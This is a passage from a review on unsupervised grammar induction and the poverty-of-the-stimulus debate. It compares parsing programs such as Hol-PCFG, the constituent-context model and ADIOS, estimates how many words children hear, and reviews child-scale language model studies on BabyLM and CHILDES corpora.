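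For example, if a = (1, 2, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), then a ⋆ b = (2, 1, 0) but b ⋆ a = (2, 0, 1). Because the order matters, the score for A containing B differs from the score for B containing A. The program compares the result with one of three learned vectors: one for left parts, one for right parts and one for single words. This scoring component has 1,539 adjustable numbers, compared with about 2.6 million in SN-PCFG. When Yamaki and colleagues substituted operations that ignore order, the English score fell from 64.6 to 50.9 or 52.3, depending on the operation.

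That score of 64.6 is an average over five runs on the Penn Treebank's full-length test sentences. Right-branching trees score 39.5 and the best possible binary trees score 84.3, so Hol-PCFG is a little over halfway between them. Its advance over SN-PCFG is more in reliability than in the best achievable score. Hol-PCFG's standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points. In Yamaki and colleagues' reruns, SN-PCFG averaged 59.7 with a standard deviation of 4.3, although its developers had originally reported 65.1.

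Hol-PCFG finds 84% of noun phrases and 82% of prepositional phrases, but only 56% of verb phrases. It finds 91% of two-word constituents and 25% of those with 20 words or more. Its score also depends on the amount of training text, rising from 49.3 with 5,000 sentences to 61.7 with 20,000. SN-PCFG does slightly better than Hol-PCFG when both are trained on 5,000 or 10,000 sentences.

A grammar that fits the data better still does not always give more accurate trees. SN-PCFG assigns the English test sentences a higher average log-probability than Hol-PCFG does (−105.8 per sentence against −108.4), yet its trees are worse. Yamaki and colleagues conclude that the training process led the two programs to different grammars. If so, Hol-PCFG's better trees came from the design of the learner and not from a closer fit to the data. This matters for the argument about children because it would mean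 that inductive bias partly determines what is learned, even in a program that has no explicit rules of English.

### Ten more languages, and Japanese without words

Yamaki and colleagues chose the program's settings on the English treebank and kept them for all other languages. If their search for settings used F1, the English score has benefited from annotation, but the treebanks of the other languages had no part in the choice. The results were:

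| Language | Left-branching | Right-branching | Hol-PCFG | Best possible binary trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 29.4 | 9.8 | 59.5 | 76.5 |
| Chinese | 9.7 | 20.0 | 51.8 | 81.1 |
| French | 5.7 | 26.4 | 50.9 | 72.1 |
| German | 10.0 | 14.7 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Polish | 10.9 | 34.2 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| Hebrew | 8.5 | 30.0 | 45.6 | 81.1 |
| Swedish | 8.4 | 30.4 | 44.6 | 64.4 |
| Hungarian | 13.3 | 12.7 | 43.9 | 58.7 |
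| Korean | 18.5 | 19.2 | 37.3 | 91.1 |
| Basque | 17.9 | 15.4 | 33.7 | 63.2 |

Japanese is the most informative case, because its phrases tend to branch to the left, and Hol-PCFG scores 30 points above the better baseline. This is good evidence for Pinker's Equipotentiality Condition, at least for finding constituents.

The program does much better in some languages than in others, however. It comes within eight points of the ceiling in German but falls more than 50 points short in Korean. Among the neural PCFGs that Yamaki and colleagues compared, it scores highest in five of the ten languages, but SN-PCFG does better in Basque, with 37.2. Park and Kim's combined system also scores higher in Basque (46.3) and Korean (42.3), though lower in Chinese and Swedish.

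Japanese writing has no spaces between words, so researchers usually divide the text into morphemes, the smallest meaningful units, before training. Yamaki and colleagues also trained Hol-PCFG on single characters. Hol-PCFG scored 58.9, almost as high as with morphemes, while SN-PCFG's score dropped from 58.1 to 44.7. Hol-PCFG also grouped the characters of 74% of the longer morphemes into their own constituents, although the training text didn't mark morpheme boundaries.

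The scoring was somewhat lenient, since it discarded any constituent that began or ended in the middle of a morpheme instead of counting it as a mistake. Written characters also give a learner more help than speech, because many Japanese characters stand for a whole morpheme. Still, the experiment removes one kind of annotation that most of this research relies on.

In another test, the program learned from about 62,000 text emoticons, such as (^_^), treating each as a sequence of characters. In new emoticons, it recovered 95% of the bracket pairs as constituents, compared with 40% for left-branching trees. The method can therefore find nested structure outside language.

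### Help from paraphrases and from other runs

Hol-PCFG gets its highest English score, 68.1, with a different training signal. A large language model writes paraphrases of each training sentence. Word sequences that recur across the paraphrases are likely to be constituents, because people and language models tend to keep phrases intact when they reword a sentence. Training rewards the program for trees that contain the most informative of these sequences.

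Paraphrases help weaker programs even more, raising the original neural PCFG from 50.8 to 63.6 and SN-PCFG from 59.7 to 67.3. But the model that writes the paraphrases has already learned English from an enormous amount of text, so a score of 68.1 is little evidence of what a learner could get from the training sentences alone. For that question, the relevant figure for Hol-PCFG is 64.6.

Another way to improve on a single run is to look for agreement between runs, which doesn't require knowing which run is best. Jin and colleagues pooled the trees from ten runs of their program and scored 65.4 on their development sentences, two points higher than the best single run.

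*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) takes this further with a program without explicit rules. The program repeatedly merges neighbouring words or phrases into a single vector, then tries to reconstruct the sentence from the final vector. During training it considers all binary trees at once, much as the inside algorithm does, and favours merges that it can undo accurately. Kemal and Lieck hope that grammatical phrases are the easiest units to compress.

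Single runs with the same data and settings differed only in their random starting point, yet the share of grammatically valid trees they produced for new sentences ranged from 1% to 100%. Kemal and Lieck therefore trained 24 models at a time, kept the eight that agreed most with the others, combined their trees by majority vote on constituents, and trained a final model on the resulting trees. Over seven repetitions, the final models produced valid trees for an average of 93% of new sentences, compared with 42% for right-branching trees.

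This result does not show an improvement on Hol-PCFG, because the two programs were tested on different tasks. Kemal and Lieck used sentences of two to eight words from an artificial grammar with a 19-word vocabulary. They counted a tree as valid if it matched any analysis the grammar allowed, and eight-word sentences had about eleven analyses on average. They have not yet tried the method on natural text.

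Kemal and Lieck's most useful finding may be that agreement between models helps in choosing between runs. Across 96 models, those that agreed more with the others tended to produce more valid trees, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Jin and colleagues found a much weaker correlation of 0.39 between fit and accuracy, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Agreement can be calculated without annotation, but Kemal and Lieck looked at scores based on the correct trees when they decided to keep eight models. When they instead chose the number using a separate artificial grammar, the trees that the models agreed on were less accurate.

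## Learning phrases from the contexts they share

In "the dog slept", the single word "she" can replace "the dog". Linguists use such substitutions to test whether words form a constituent. A program cannot ask a speaker whether a substitution works, but it can look for word sequences that occur in the same contexts. Zellig Harris proposed that such sequences are probably phrases of the same kind, an idea that Clark and Eyraud later turned into a theorem about substitutable languages.

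Between 2001 and 2010, several programs based on this idea found phrases in real English, and some clearly beat right-branching trees. Their scores are now of historical interest only, because most of these programs read part-of-speech tags and were tested mainly on sentences of up to ten words, whereas current programs learn from words and parse sentences of any length. But the researchers also drew conclusions about innateness from their results.

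### Phrases and fragments

Take four sentences:

1. the dog slept
2. a cat slept
3. we saw the dog
4. we fed the dog

"The dog" and "a cat" both occur between the start of a sentence and "slept". A learner that treats them as the same kind of phrase and has heard "we saw the dog" can predict "we saw a cat", which it has never heard. However, "saw the" and "fed the" also share a context, "we … dog", though neither is a constituent.

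The same thing happens in large corpora. In *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, Clark (2001) represented 12 million words of the British National Corpus as part-of-speech tags and sorted the 753 most frequent tag sequences into 100 groups by the contexts they appeared in. One group contained noun phrases, such as article–noun and article–adjective–noun. Others were just as coherent but contained fragments, such as noun–article.

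Grouping the words that best predict each other does not solve this problem, as in de Marcken's example of "walking on ice". In the Penn Treebank, a preposition and an article predict each other slightly better than an article and a noun do (1.37 against 1.27 on the measure Clark uses).

Clark instead asked whether the word before a sequence helps to predict the word after it. The measure is mutual information, where x is the word before and y the word after:

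I = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

In the four sentences it separates the two groups:

| Group | Contexts | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| the dog, a cat | start … slept (twice), saw … end, fed … end | 1 bit |
| saw the, fed the | we … dog (twice) | 0 bits |

A noun phrase usually has a verb after it when it starts a sentence, but often ends the sentence when it follows a verb. By contrast, a noun has to follow "saw the", whatever comes before "saw". The test also wrongly gives 0 bits to the verb phrases "saw the dog" and "fed the dog", because in this tiny corpus both always stand between "we" and the end of the sentence. Clark notes that the test will miss any type of phrase that occurs in only one position in one rule.

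Nearby words in the real corpus always have some mutual information, which shrinks with distance, so Clark compared each group's mutual information with the amount expected for its length. Article–noun sequences scored 0.11 against an expected 0.04, and preposition–article sequences scored 0.01 against an expected 0.03. The test rejected 55 of the 100 groups.

Clark's program then built a grammar. It began with one rule for every sentence type in the corpus, and in each round it made a category from the group that most shortened the total description. After 40 rounds it had found rules such as "a noun phrase can become a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase", which can apply to its own output. On the ATIS flight enquiries the grammar had an F1 of 42.0. Clark reports 40.5 for right-branching trees on this corpus, but Klein and Manning report 42.9, so it is unclear whether the program beat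 this baseline. The program was also at a disadvantage because it had learned from very different text.

### The constituent-context model

Clark's program first grouped sequences and then filtered out the fragments. Klein and Manning combined the two steps in their program of 2002, the constituent-context model. It considers every stretch of words in a sentence, including those that are not constituents. A ten-word sentence has 45 stretches of two or more words, and a binary tree makes only 9 of them constituents. The model gives a sentence and a tree this joint probability:

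P(sentence, tree) = P(tree) × Π (over stretches) P(words | status) × P(context | status)

A stretch's "status" is whether the tree makes it a constituent. All binary trees have the same P(tree), and constituents cannot partly overlap. The model has no rules and, in its basic version, no categories such as "noun phrase".

It learns by expectation-maximization. Suppose the corpus is "she slept" and "the dog slept". The second sentence has two possible trees, which start with a weight of 1/2 each. The first round of counting gives:

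| Stretch | Context | Count as constituent | Count as non-constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | start … slept | 1 | 0 |
| the dog | start … slept | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| dog slept | the … end | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A single word is always a constituent, so "she" adds a full count. The context "start … slept" now has 1½ counts for surrounding a constituent and ½ against, while "the … end" has ½ for and ½ against. This makes the tree with [the dog] three times as probable as the other, so its weight rises to 3/4, and to 189/190 after one more round. Pronouns and other short phrases help the program recognise longer phrases that occur in the same places.

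For every tag sequence and context, the real program added 10 imaginary occurrences as a constituent and 50 as a non-constituent, because most stretches of a sentence are not constituents. It also needed initial weights for the trees of longer sentences. Equal weights favoured balanced trees, which led the program to group subjects with verbs. Klein and Manning therefore based the weights on splitting each sentence at a random point, then splitting the parts in the same way, which gives lopsided trees more weight. This preference is not specific to English and does not favour left or right branching, but it did help the program reach the analysis that linguists prefer.

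This program scored an F1 of 71 on WSJ-10, the newspaper sentences of up to ten words, when it used the treebank's tags, and 63.2 when it used induced word classes. Right-branching trees scored 60. The program has no random starting point, so it gives the same result every time. Its F1 also never fell as the probability of the corpus rose, a drop seen in much of the work on PCFGs.

With induced classes, the program scored lower overall and recovered 53% of noun phrases, down from 83%, but it recovered 90% of verb phrases, up from 79%. The procedure that made the 200 word classes had spread nouns across many of them, so each sequence of classes that formed a noun phrase became rarer.

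### Links between words

Two years later, Klein and Manning's *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* added a model of dependencies. A dependency links a word to the word it belongs with, called its head. In "factory payrolls fell in September", "payrolls" and "in" depend on "fell", "factory" depends on "payrolls", and "September" depends on "in".

Earlier programs had done badly at finding such links. Mark Paskin trained one on more than 30 million words of news, and it did worse than chance because it linked words on the same topic, such as "congress" and "bill". Programs that used word classes avoided this problem but could not learn that a verb has only one subject, so when given two nouns and a verb, they attached both nouns to the verb.

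Klein and Manning's model fixes this by giving each head a probability of stopping. On each side of a head, the model decides whether to add a dependent, chooses the dependent's word class, and then decides again. The decision to stop depends on the head's class, the side, and whether the head already has a dependent there. For the left side of "fell", the probability is:

P(continue | verb, left, none yet) × P(noun | verb, left) × P(stop | verb, left, has one)

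If verbs usually take only one dependent on the left, "factory" has to attach to "payrolls" instead. The program again learns by expectation-maximization, starting from a guess that favours links between nearby words.

Given the treebank's tags, the model chose the correct head for 43.2% of its links, compared with 33.6% for the better of two baselines that linked every word to its neighbour. It most often differed from the treebank by treating "the" as the head of "the dog", an analysis that many linguists defend. Counting that analysis as correct raised the score to 55.7%.

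The dependency model alone is poor at finding constituents, but it complements the constituent-context model. Klein and Manning combined them by multiplying the two probabilities for each tree. The table gives F1 on sentences of up to ten words, with the treebanks' own tags unless the row says otherwise:

| Model | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching trees | 61.7 | 43.3 | 37.8 |
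| Dependency model | 52.1 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Constituent-context model | 71.9 | 61.6 | 45.0 |
| Combined model | 77.6 | 63.9 | 43.3 |
| Combined, induced word classes | 72.9 | – | – |
| Best possible binary trees | 88.1 | 72.1 | 70.1 |

The English sentences again come from WSJ-10. The right-branching score is 61.7 instead of 60 because this time Klein and Manning counted whole sentences as constituents and pooled the results over the corpus.

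The figure of 72.9 is the most relevant to children, because nobody had labelled the words. It is 11 points above the figure for right-branching trees, and the program learned its trees from fewer than 75,000 words, although the word classes came from a larger amount of text. In Chinese, however, the combination did worse than either of its parts. Klein and Manning attribute this partly to the many fragments that the Chinese treebank leaves unanalysed.

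### Every possible subtree

Rens Bod's unsupervised data-oriented parsing makes fewer assumptions about which pieces of a sentence matter. According to Clark and Lappin, it generates all the binary trees for a sentence, along with all their subtrees, and builds each new tree from as few of these pieces as possible. If several trees tie, it chooses the one whose pieces occur most often in the text it has already parsed.

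Suppose the program has seen "we fed a cat" and "the dog slept", and now has to parse "we fed the dog". It can take "we fed …" from the first sentence and insert "the dog" from the second. This produces two possible trees, each built from two pieces: [we [fed [the dog]]] and [[we fed] [the dog]]. Both group "the dog" as a phrase, and the program would need the frequency of the pieces in a larger corpus to choose between them.

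A piece can also have a gap in the middle, so the program can store "more … than …" as a unit, which a simple PCFG cannot do. But the method requires an enormous number of subtrees. Bod's best version scored 82.9 on the corpus that Klein and Manning used. A more efficient version, which converts the subtrees into a kind of PCFG, scored 77.9, about the same as Klein and Manning's combined model.

### Patterns in raw sentences

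ADIOS, short for "automatic distillation of structure", works on words without tags. In *Unsupervised context sensitive language acquisition from a large corpus*, Solan, Horn and colleagues ran it on 300,000 sentences parents said to their children, about 1.3 million words from the CHILDES archive.

The program stores the corpus as a network, with words as points and sentences as paths through them. It looks for paths that run together, separate at one point and join again. From "is that a cat?", "is that a dog?" and "and is that a horse?", it extracts the pattern "is that a {cat, dog, horse}?". To avoid accidental overlaps, it favors sequences that are much more probable as a whole than one would predict from their adjacent word pairs. Each pattern becomes a new point in the network and can form part of larger patterns.

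ADIOS treats the words in a slot as interchangeable only within that slot's pattern. It therefore generalizes less than Clark and Eyraud's learner, which swaps such strings everywhere, but it has to store far more patterns. After 14 days of computing, it had 3,400 patterns and 3,200 sets of interchangeable items.

The patterns can generate new sentences, but judging those sentences is hard because no treebank lists everything that English allows. Solan and colleagues printed examples generated from the parents' speech next to real sentences with the same structure. The program produced "what does Spot say?", which matches a parent's "where does it go?". It also produced "there's a cup and there's some lambs". These examples show that the program can recombine what it has learned, but not how often it produces nonsense.

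In *Bridging computational, formal and psycholinguistic approaches to language*, Edelman, Solan and colleagues (2004) got an exact answer by training ADIOS on 400 sentences from an artificial grammar. They then generated about 1.9 million sentences from the patterns it had learned. Of these, 97% also appeared in a sample of 3.6 million sentences from the true grammar, and they covered 53% of that sample. ADIOS therefore made few mistakes but missed almost half of the language. The grammar had a small vocabulary and included sentences such as "that Pam laughs worries a dog, doesn't it?", so the result is weak evidence of how accurate ADIOS would be on parents' speech.

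Solan and colleagues also gave the version trained on CHILDES a multiple-choice test that Swedish schools use for learners of English. The program had to pick the most grammatical of three options for each of 100 questions. It gave a definite answer to half of them and got 60% of those right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A model based only on which pairs of words occur together answered 20% of the questions and got 45% of those right.

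Solan and colleagues describe this performance as "intermediate", a level that starts at 50% on the test. But getting 60% of half the questions right gives about 30 correct answers, and guessing the rest would add about 17, so the total would be just below that level. The students' average was 65%. The test does show that ADIOS had learned something about English beyond word pairs, even though it learned from speech to small children, which was a poor match for a school examination.

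The group's later work was more explicitly about children. In *An empirical generative framework for computational modeling of language acquisition*, Waterfall, Sandbank and colleagues (2010) sought a grammar that generates sentences, can be learned by a program from realistic data, performs well on a large scale, and is psychologically real. They presented new methods for learning such grammars from raw CHILDES transcripts and assessed the sentences the grammars generate. They also found that child-directed speech has statistically prominent structural properties which, according to experiments and long-term studies, may make language easier to learn. They described their work as progress towards a model that meets all four requirements, and outlined how the next model might do so.

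### What the researchers concluded about innateness

Clark's thesis has the boldest conclusion, that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is "unsupported by the evidence". Clark described the argument as setting a minimum for how much knowledge of language must be inborn, and thought the thesis had lowered this minimum, "perhaps to zero". But Clark conceded that the syntax program had not learned any of the complex constructions that nativists cite, and that developing it entirely on English might have built some knowledge of English into it. Another of Clark's programs, which learned word classes, found function words such as "the" first, while children first say content words such as nouns. Clark suggested that children may learn function words before they use them.

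Klein and Manning argued that the amount of structure their programs recovered shows how strongly the data support that structure, which "undermines" the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They did not claim that children learn the way their programs do. Solan and colleagues more cautiously offered ADIOS as evidence relevant to the debate, but left questions, passives and the reference of pronouns to future work.

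By 2010, Clark and Lappin thought that such results had weakened the case for strong inborn biases specific to language. They noted that nativists could reply that most of these programs consider only grammars with nested phrases, and that this restriction may be the kind of inborn knowledge nativists have in mind. Citing Perfors and colleagues' work on child-directed speech, they answered that a learner can derive a preference for nested phrases from a general preference for simplicity. That answer shows where the restriction could come from, but most of the programs had it built in and did not have to learn it.

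Later research has strengthened one part of these conclusions, that text contains a great deal of information about phrases. In 2004 it was reasonable to object that the best scores depended on hand-made tags and short sentences, but programs such as Hol-PCFG now need neither.

The inference that a program that finds phrases can also learn the whole grammar has held up less well. All these programs face the objection Berwick and colleagues raised in 2011, that a program can find a language's phrases without learning which operations on them are allowed. Recent studies therefore test individual rules directly, usually with language models and minimal pairs.

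## How much language children hear and what the corpora contain

Applying Pinker's Input Condition to a program requires knowing how many words a child hears and what the program's input text contains.

### From one day to five years

Nobody has recorded everything that a child hears in five years, so every estimate scales up from a sample. For *Growing Up in a Digital World*, researchers recorded 84 two-year-olds with LENA, a small device that the child carries in a pocket. Its software estimates how many words adults speak nearby, and the average was 17,267 words a day. If that rate held from birth to the fifth birthday, the total would be:

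17,267 words × 365 days × 5 years ≈ 31.5 million words

The child who heard the fewest words, 4,228 a day, would reach 7.7 million, and the child who heard the most, 34,418 a day, would reach 62.8 million. These extremes probably exaggerate the lasting differences between families, because the same family talks much more on some days than on others.

Hourly figures lead to similar totals. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews 13 home studies with averages between 972 and 2,729 adult words an hour. At twelve such hours a day, a child would hear 21 to 60 million words in five years. But some of those recordings lasted only ten minutes, and people may talk more than usual when they know someone is recording.

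Yang and colleagues used three published ranges for the number of words a child hears by age five to decide how much text to give their models. The oldest range, 15 to 55 million, comes from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who visited 42 American families once a month and recorded an hour of talk each time. According to Brookes Publishing's summary of their book on the study, *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children*, they extrapolated from 1,318 transcripts to estimate that a child in a professional family hears almost 45 million words in the first four years of life, and a child in a family on welfare 13 million. Adding a fifth year at the same rate gives 56 and 16 million. The poorest group contained only six children, and the visits usually took place in the early evening, when families talk a lot.

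The second range, 10 to 35 million, comes from Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, who repeated Hart and Risley's study with LENA. WBGO (2018) reported that they collected 49,765 hours of recordings from 329 families. By age four, the gap between high-income and low-income children was about 4 million words, compared with more than 30 million in the original study. Only the most talkative 2% of families and the quietest 2% differed by nearly as much as Hart and Risley's groups.

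The third range comes from Frank (2023), *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, and its limits are rough. The upper limit is about a million words a month, and the lower limit, for children in homes with little talk, is about 100,000. Over 60 months, these rates give 60 million and 6 million words.

All three ranges include 15 to 35 million words. Johnson cites an estimate of 4.28 million sentences, which would also fall in this range, at about 26 million words, if the sentences were as short as most that adults say to small children. But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the studies counted different things. Hart and Risley counted words that parents addressed to the child. LENA cannot distinguish speech to the child from speech to someone else in the room, so Gilkerson's figures include speech that the child only overheard.

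### Does overheard speech count?

In some societies, the answer to this question determines whether children get much input at all. The Tsimane live by foraging and farming in lowland Bolivia. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people talk directly to a Tsimane child under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. At an assumed 150 words a minute and twelve hours of daylight, that is at most 1,800 words a day, or 3.3 million in five years. This is well below all three ranges, yet Tsimane children learn their language. Either they learn a good deal from overhearing other people, or a few million words are enough. If a few million words are enough, most of the programs described as having a child's amount of input have had far too much.

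Researchers who build training corpora disagree about which language to include. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) used only speech addressed to children, on the grounds that it is more central to a child's experience than speech between adults. Yang and colleagues included other conversation and subtitles, since children also overhear adults and watch television. Bazin and colleagues doubt that a child learns as much from a word on television as from the same word spoken by a parent who is pointing at something.

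Within a society, the amount of speech children hear follows income less closely than Hart and Risley's figures suggest. Another team recorded children in five poor and working-class communities and called the result a "failed replication". According to WBGO, the lowest-income children in South Baltimore heard 1.7 times as many words an hour as Hart and Risley's poorest group. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson and colleagues, 2023) studied children in cities, farming villages and communities that farm and forage. Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech, but their mothers' education made no significant difference. The study measured how much the children vocalised, so it does not show that more talk leads to better grammar.

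The children who hear the least language matter most for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because they also acquire the grammar of their language. A program that needs 60 million words therefore does not show that general methods would have been enough for a child who heard 6 million.

### The corpora beside the child

The table compares the main collections of text with these estimates. The last column shows how long a child who hears 17,267 words a day would take to hear as many words as each collection contains. The figures for CHILDES and current large models come from *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026).

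| Corpus | Words | Source | Kind of language | Listening time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, newspaper part | about 1 million | *Wall Street Journal* | Edited news articles | 2 months |
| BabyView, 2026 release | 4.7 million | Cameras that children wear at home | Family talk, transcribed by software | 9 months |
| BabyLM, small set | 10 million | Mixed | Conversation, subtitles, books, simple articles | 19 months |
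| English CHILDES | about 29 million | Many separate studies of children | Transcripts of adults and children talking | 4½ years |
| BabyLM, large set | 100 million | Mixed | As in the small set | 16 years |
| BabyBabelLM, each of more than 45 languages | 1, 10 or 100 million | Mixed, depending on the language | From almost all speech to almost all writing | 2 months to 16 years |
| Current large language models | 1 to 10 trillion | Mostly the internet | Nearly every kind of writing | 160,000 to 1.6 million years |

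Any child hears more words than the Penn Treebank contains, but its sentences come from a newspaper and are unlike what children hear. Most of the F1 scores for English in the earlier sections come from programs that learned from these sentences, so the scores do not show how much information about phrases speech to a two-year-old contains.

English CHILDES holds about as many words as one child hears in five years, but they come from short samples of many families, which different researchers collected by different methods. Training data drawn from the whole archive therefore includes more speakers and topics than a single child encounters, but only fragments of any one child's experience. Bazin and colleagues add that many of the words are the children's own, although researchers often treat the whole archive as child-directed speech.

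Large language models are trained on too much text to be compared with children. Frank estimates that they receive up to 100,000 times as much language as children do. Even someone who reads two or three books a week has encountered only about 400 million words by the age of 20.

### What makes a corpus "developmentally plausible"?

BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Its organisers call its corpora "developmentally plausible", but other researchers use the same phrase for quite different mixtures. Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on how much of such a corpus should be transcribed speech, or how much of that speech should be addressed to children.

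The winners of the second competition mixed the official corpus in equal parts with educational web pages and machine-written texts, so the mix was 19% transcribed speech and 10% child-directed speech. In the third competition, the winner of the 10-million-word track used a corpus that was 58% transcribed speech but had no child-directed speech. Both entries stayed within the word limit, although most models in this research are trained on the same text several times. Such a model may show that 10 million words can be enough to learn a piece of grammar, but they were not the words a toddler would hear.

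Yang and colleagues tried to stay closer to children's experience, with about three quarters transcribed speech in their collections of 10 to 50 million words. Their mixture still changes as it grows:

| Source | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 40% | 18% | 9% |
| Film and television subtitles | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Conversations between adults | 15% | 18% | 9% |
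| Machine-written children's stories | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 10% | 8% | 26% |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 5% | 8% | 14% |

A model trained on 50 million words therefore gets more language than one trained on 10 million, and a different mixture of it. Yang and colleagues found that their models improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew, and the changing mixture may be part of the reason.

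Each source in these corpora is open to dispute. Subtitles resemble conversation, but many are translations of scripts. Including some books is justified because parents read to children from an early age, and the sentences in children's books are often richer than those in conversation, but this doesn't settle how much written text to include. The Italian part of BabyBabelLM even includes archives of final examinations from secondary schools.

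Machine-written stories use simple words and suit a child's interests, but the model that wrote them learned from vastly more text than a child hears. Its sentences may pass on some of what it learned, so their word count understates how much language went into producing them. Frank still considers generated text a promising way around the shortage of transcripts.

A word limit also does not stop researchers from adding teaching material. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a limit of 102 million Chinese words. The winning team's 93 million words included 6.8 million words of facts it had added, mainly about the pronunciation and structure of written characters, along with grammar examples generated by rule. The competition's rules allowed this, and it also tested knowledge of characters, but no child learns to speak from such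 material.

### Models trained on one child's input

Two studies from Stanford University avoid mixing sources by using BabyView, whose recordings all come from one project. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained separate models on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and further models on transcripts from several families combined. They tested the models' grammar on Zorro, a collection of minimal pairs with vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, where guessing scores 50%.

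The table shows results for two kinds of neural network. GPT-2 learns to predict each word from the words before it, and GPT-BERT also learns to fill in gaps. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training text | Tokens | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| The family with the most text | 726,000 | 58.1% | 59.1% |
| A sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 59.9% |
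| Everything from all 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 67.0% |

Using about four times as much text raised the scores by seven to ten points. Taking the same amount of text from 20 families instead of one made little difference.

Feng and colleagues also report substantial differences between families. GPT-2 scored 59.5% when trained on 258,000 tokens from one family but 56.0% when trained on 570,000 from another. To find out why, they measured 175 features of the transcripts, such as how strongly neighbouring words are associated, and concluded that the composition of the input matters as well as its size.

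The evidence for this is weak. Scores for the same family often varied by two or three points when only the random starting point of training changed. With 175 features and 25 sets of training text, some features will correlate with the scores by chance, and several of the best predictors were measures of size. The larger version of GPT-BERT averaged 61.8% after training on just 3,457 tokens from one family, more than it reached with 726,000 from another, and that result is especially hard to take as a sign of good input.

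Later in 2026, Feng and Frank, in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, compared 16 children using equal amounts of data. They drew three samples of 100,000 words for each child and trained three models on each sample, for a total of 144 models. At the average rate above, 100,000 words is less than six days of talk.

Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, equivalent to about 1.7 times the probability per word. About 95% of the advantage came from words missing from the model's training sample, although these made up only 6% of the words tested. They include names, household expressions and transcription errors. The advantage shrank over time but was still 0.46 bits on recordings made six to twelve months later.

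By contrast, models trained on different children's data had similar grammar scores on Zorro, with differences that were small compared with those between samples and training runs. This makes it less likely that the families in *Baby Scale* differed much in how useful their speech was for learning grammar, at least for models of this kind.

Feng and Frank then repeated the comparison with a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four before it by counting how often such sequences occur, and which cannot represent phrases. When trained on one child's speech and tested on another's, it did well on largely the same pairings as the neural network, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.91 across the 240 pairings of different children. A model can therefore learn a household's vocabulary and habits by doing little more than counting word sequences.

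With samples this small, the 5-gram model, which counts word sequences, also predicted words better than GPT-2. When both models predicted the same familiar words from BabyView, GPT-2 overtook the 5-gram model only somewhere between 800,000 and 1.6 million words of training text, or between 400,000 and 800,000 with better training settings. A neural network's poor grammar after 100,000 words is therefore weak evidence that the input is poor, since the network had not yet learned to use even word sequences well.

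Feng and Frank also trained models on conversations that a language model had written for an imaginary two-year-old. When trained on 800,000 to 3.2 million words, the larger GPT-2 models scored 4.5 points higher on Zorro after real family talk than after the artificial conversations. The 5-gram model reproduced only part of this advantage, scoring 1.7 points higher. The results differed most for words such as "ever", which is fine in "Only Sarah has ever left" but not in "Even Sarah has ever left". Training on real rather than artificial conversations raised GPT-2's score on such pairs by 32 points and lowered the 5-gram model's by 14. Feng and Frank could not explain the difference, but GPT-2 must have used something other than counts of short sequences.

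An overall score can hide such contrasts. After training on only 25,000 words of family talk, GPT-2 scored 59.4% on Zorro, up from 48.4% before training. Some of the gain came from choosing between pronouns such as "she" and "her", but subject-verb agreement had not improved at all.

Feng and Frank also varied the number of children who contributed to a fixed 100,000 words. Speech from more children made the models better at predicting talk from the whole group but had no clear effect on grammar, though there were slight signs of improvement with 250,000 words. Including children's own speech in the training text made no difference to grammar either. Models scored 57.9% without it and 58.0% when Feng and Frank removed the same amount of text at random. Leaving children's words in CHILDES may therefore distort grammar results less than one might expect.

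### Child-directed speech against Wikipedia

Adults use short sentences and simple words with small children, and many researchers have assumed that this makes language easier to learn. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues found some support for this idea in language models. Their model BabyBERTa, trained on 5 million words of speech to children, did about as well on tests of grammar as a much larger model trained on 30 billion words of other text.

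Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested whether this holds more widely. They trained two kinds of neural network from scratch on what adults said to children in the English, French and German parts of CHILDES, and separately on the same amount of text from Wikipedia. Each language had between 2.3 and 4.3 million words of speech to children.

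In English, the average sentence has 6 words in CHILDES and 25 in Wikipedia, and about 40% of the CHILDES sentences are questions. A new word appears once every 200 words in CHILDES and once every 38 in Wikipedia.

The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs that the GPT-2 models got right. CLAMS tests only subject-verb agreement. FIT-CLAMS is Padovani and colleagues' own version of CLAMS, shown here with the words they chose to suit CHILDES.

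| Test | Trained on CHILDES | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, English | 61 | 61 |
| Zorro, English | 76 | 69 |
| CLAMS, English | 60 | 71 |
| CLAMS, French | 64 | 80 |
| CLAMS, German | 69 | 81 |
| FIT-CLAMS, English | 63 | 72 |
| FIT-CLAMS, French | 78 | 86 |
| FIT-CLAMS, German | 73 | 83 |

CHILDES gave better results only on Zorro, partly because Zorro includes pairs of questions. The other kind of network, which fills in gaps, showed no advantage for CHILDES even on Zorro (66% against 67%).

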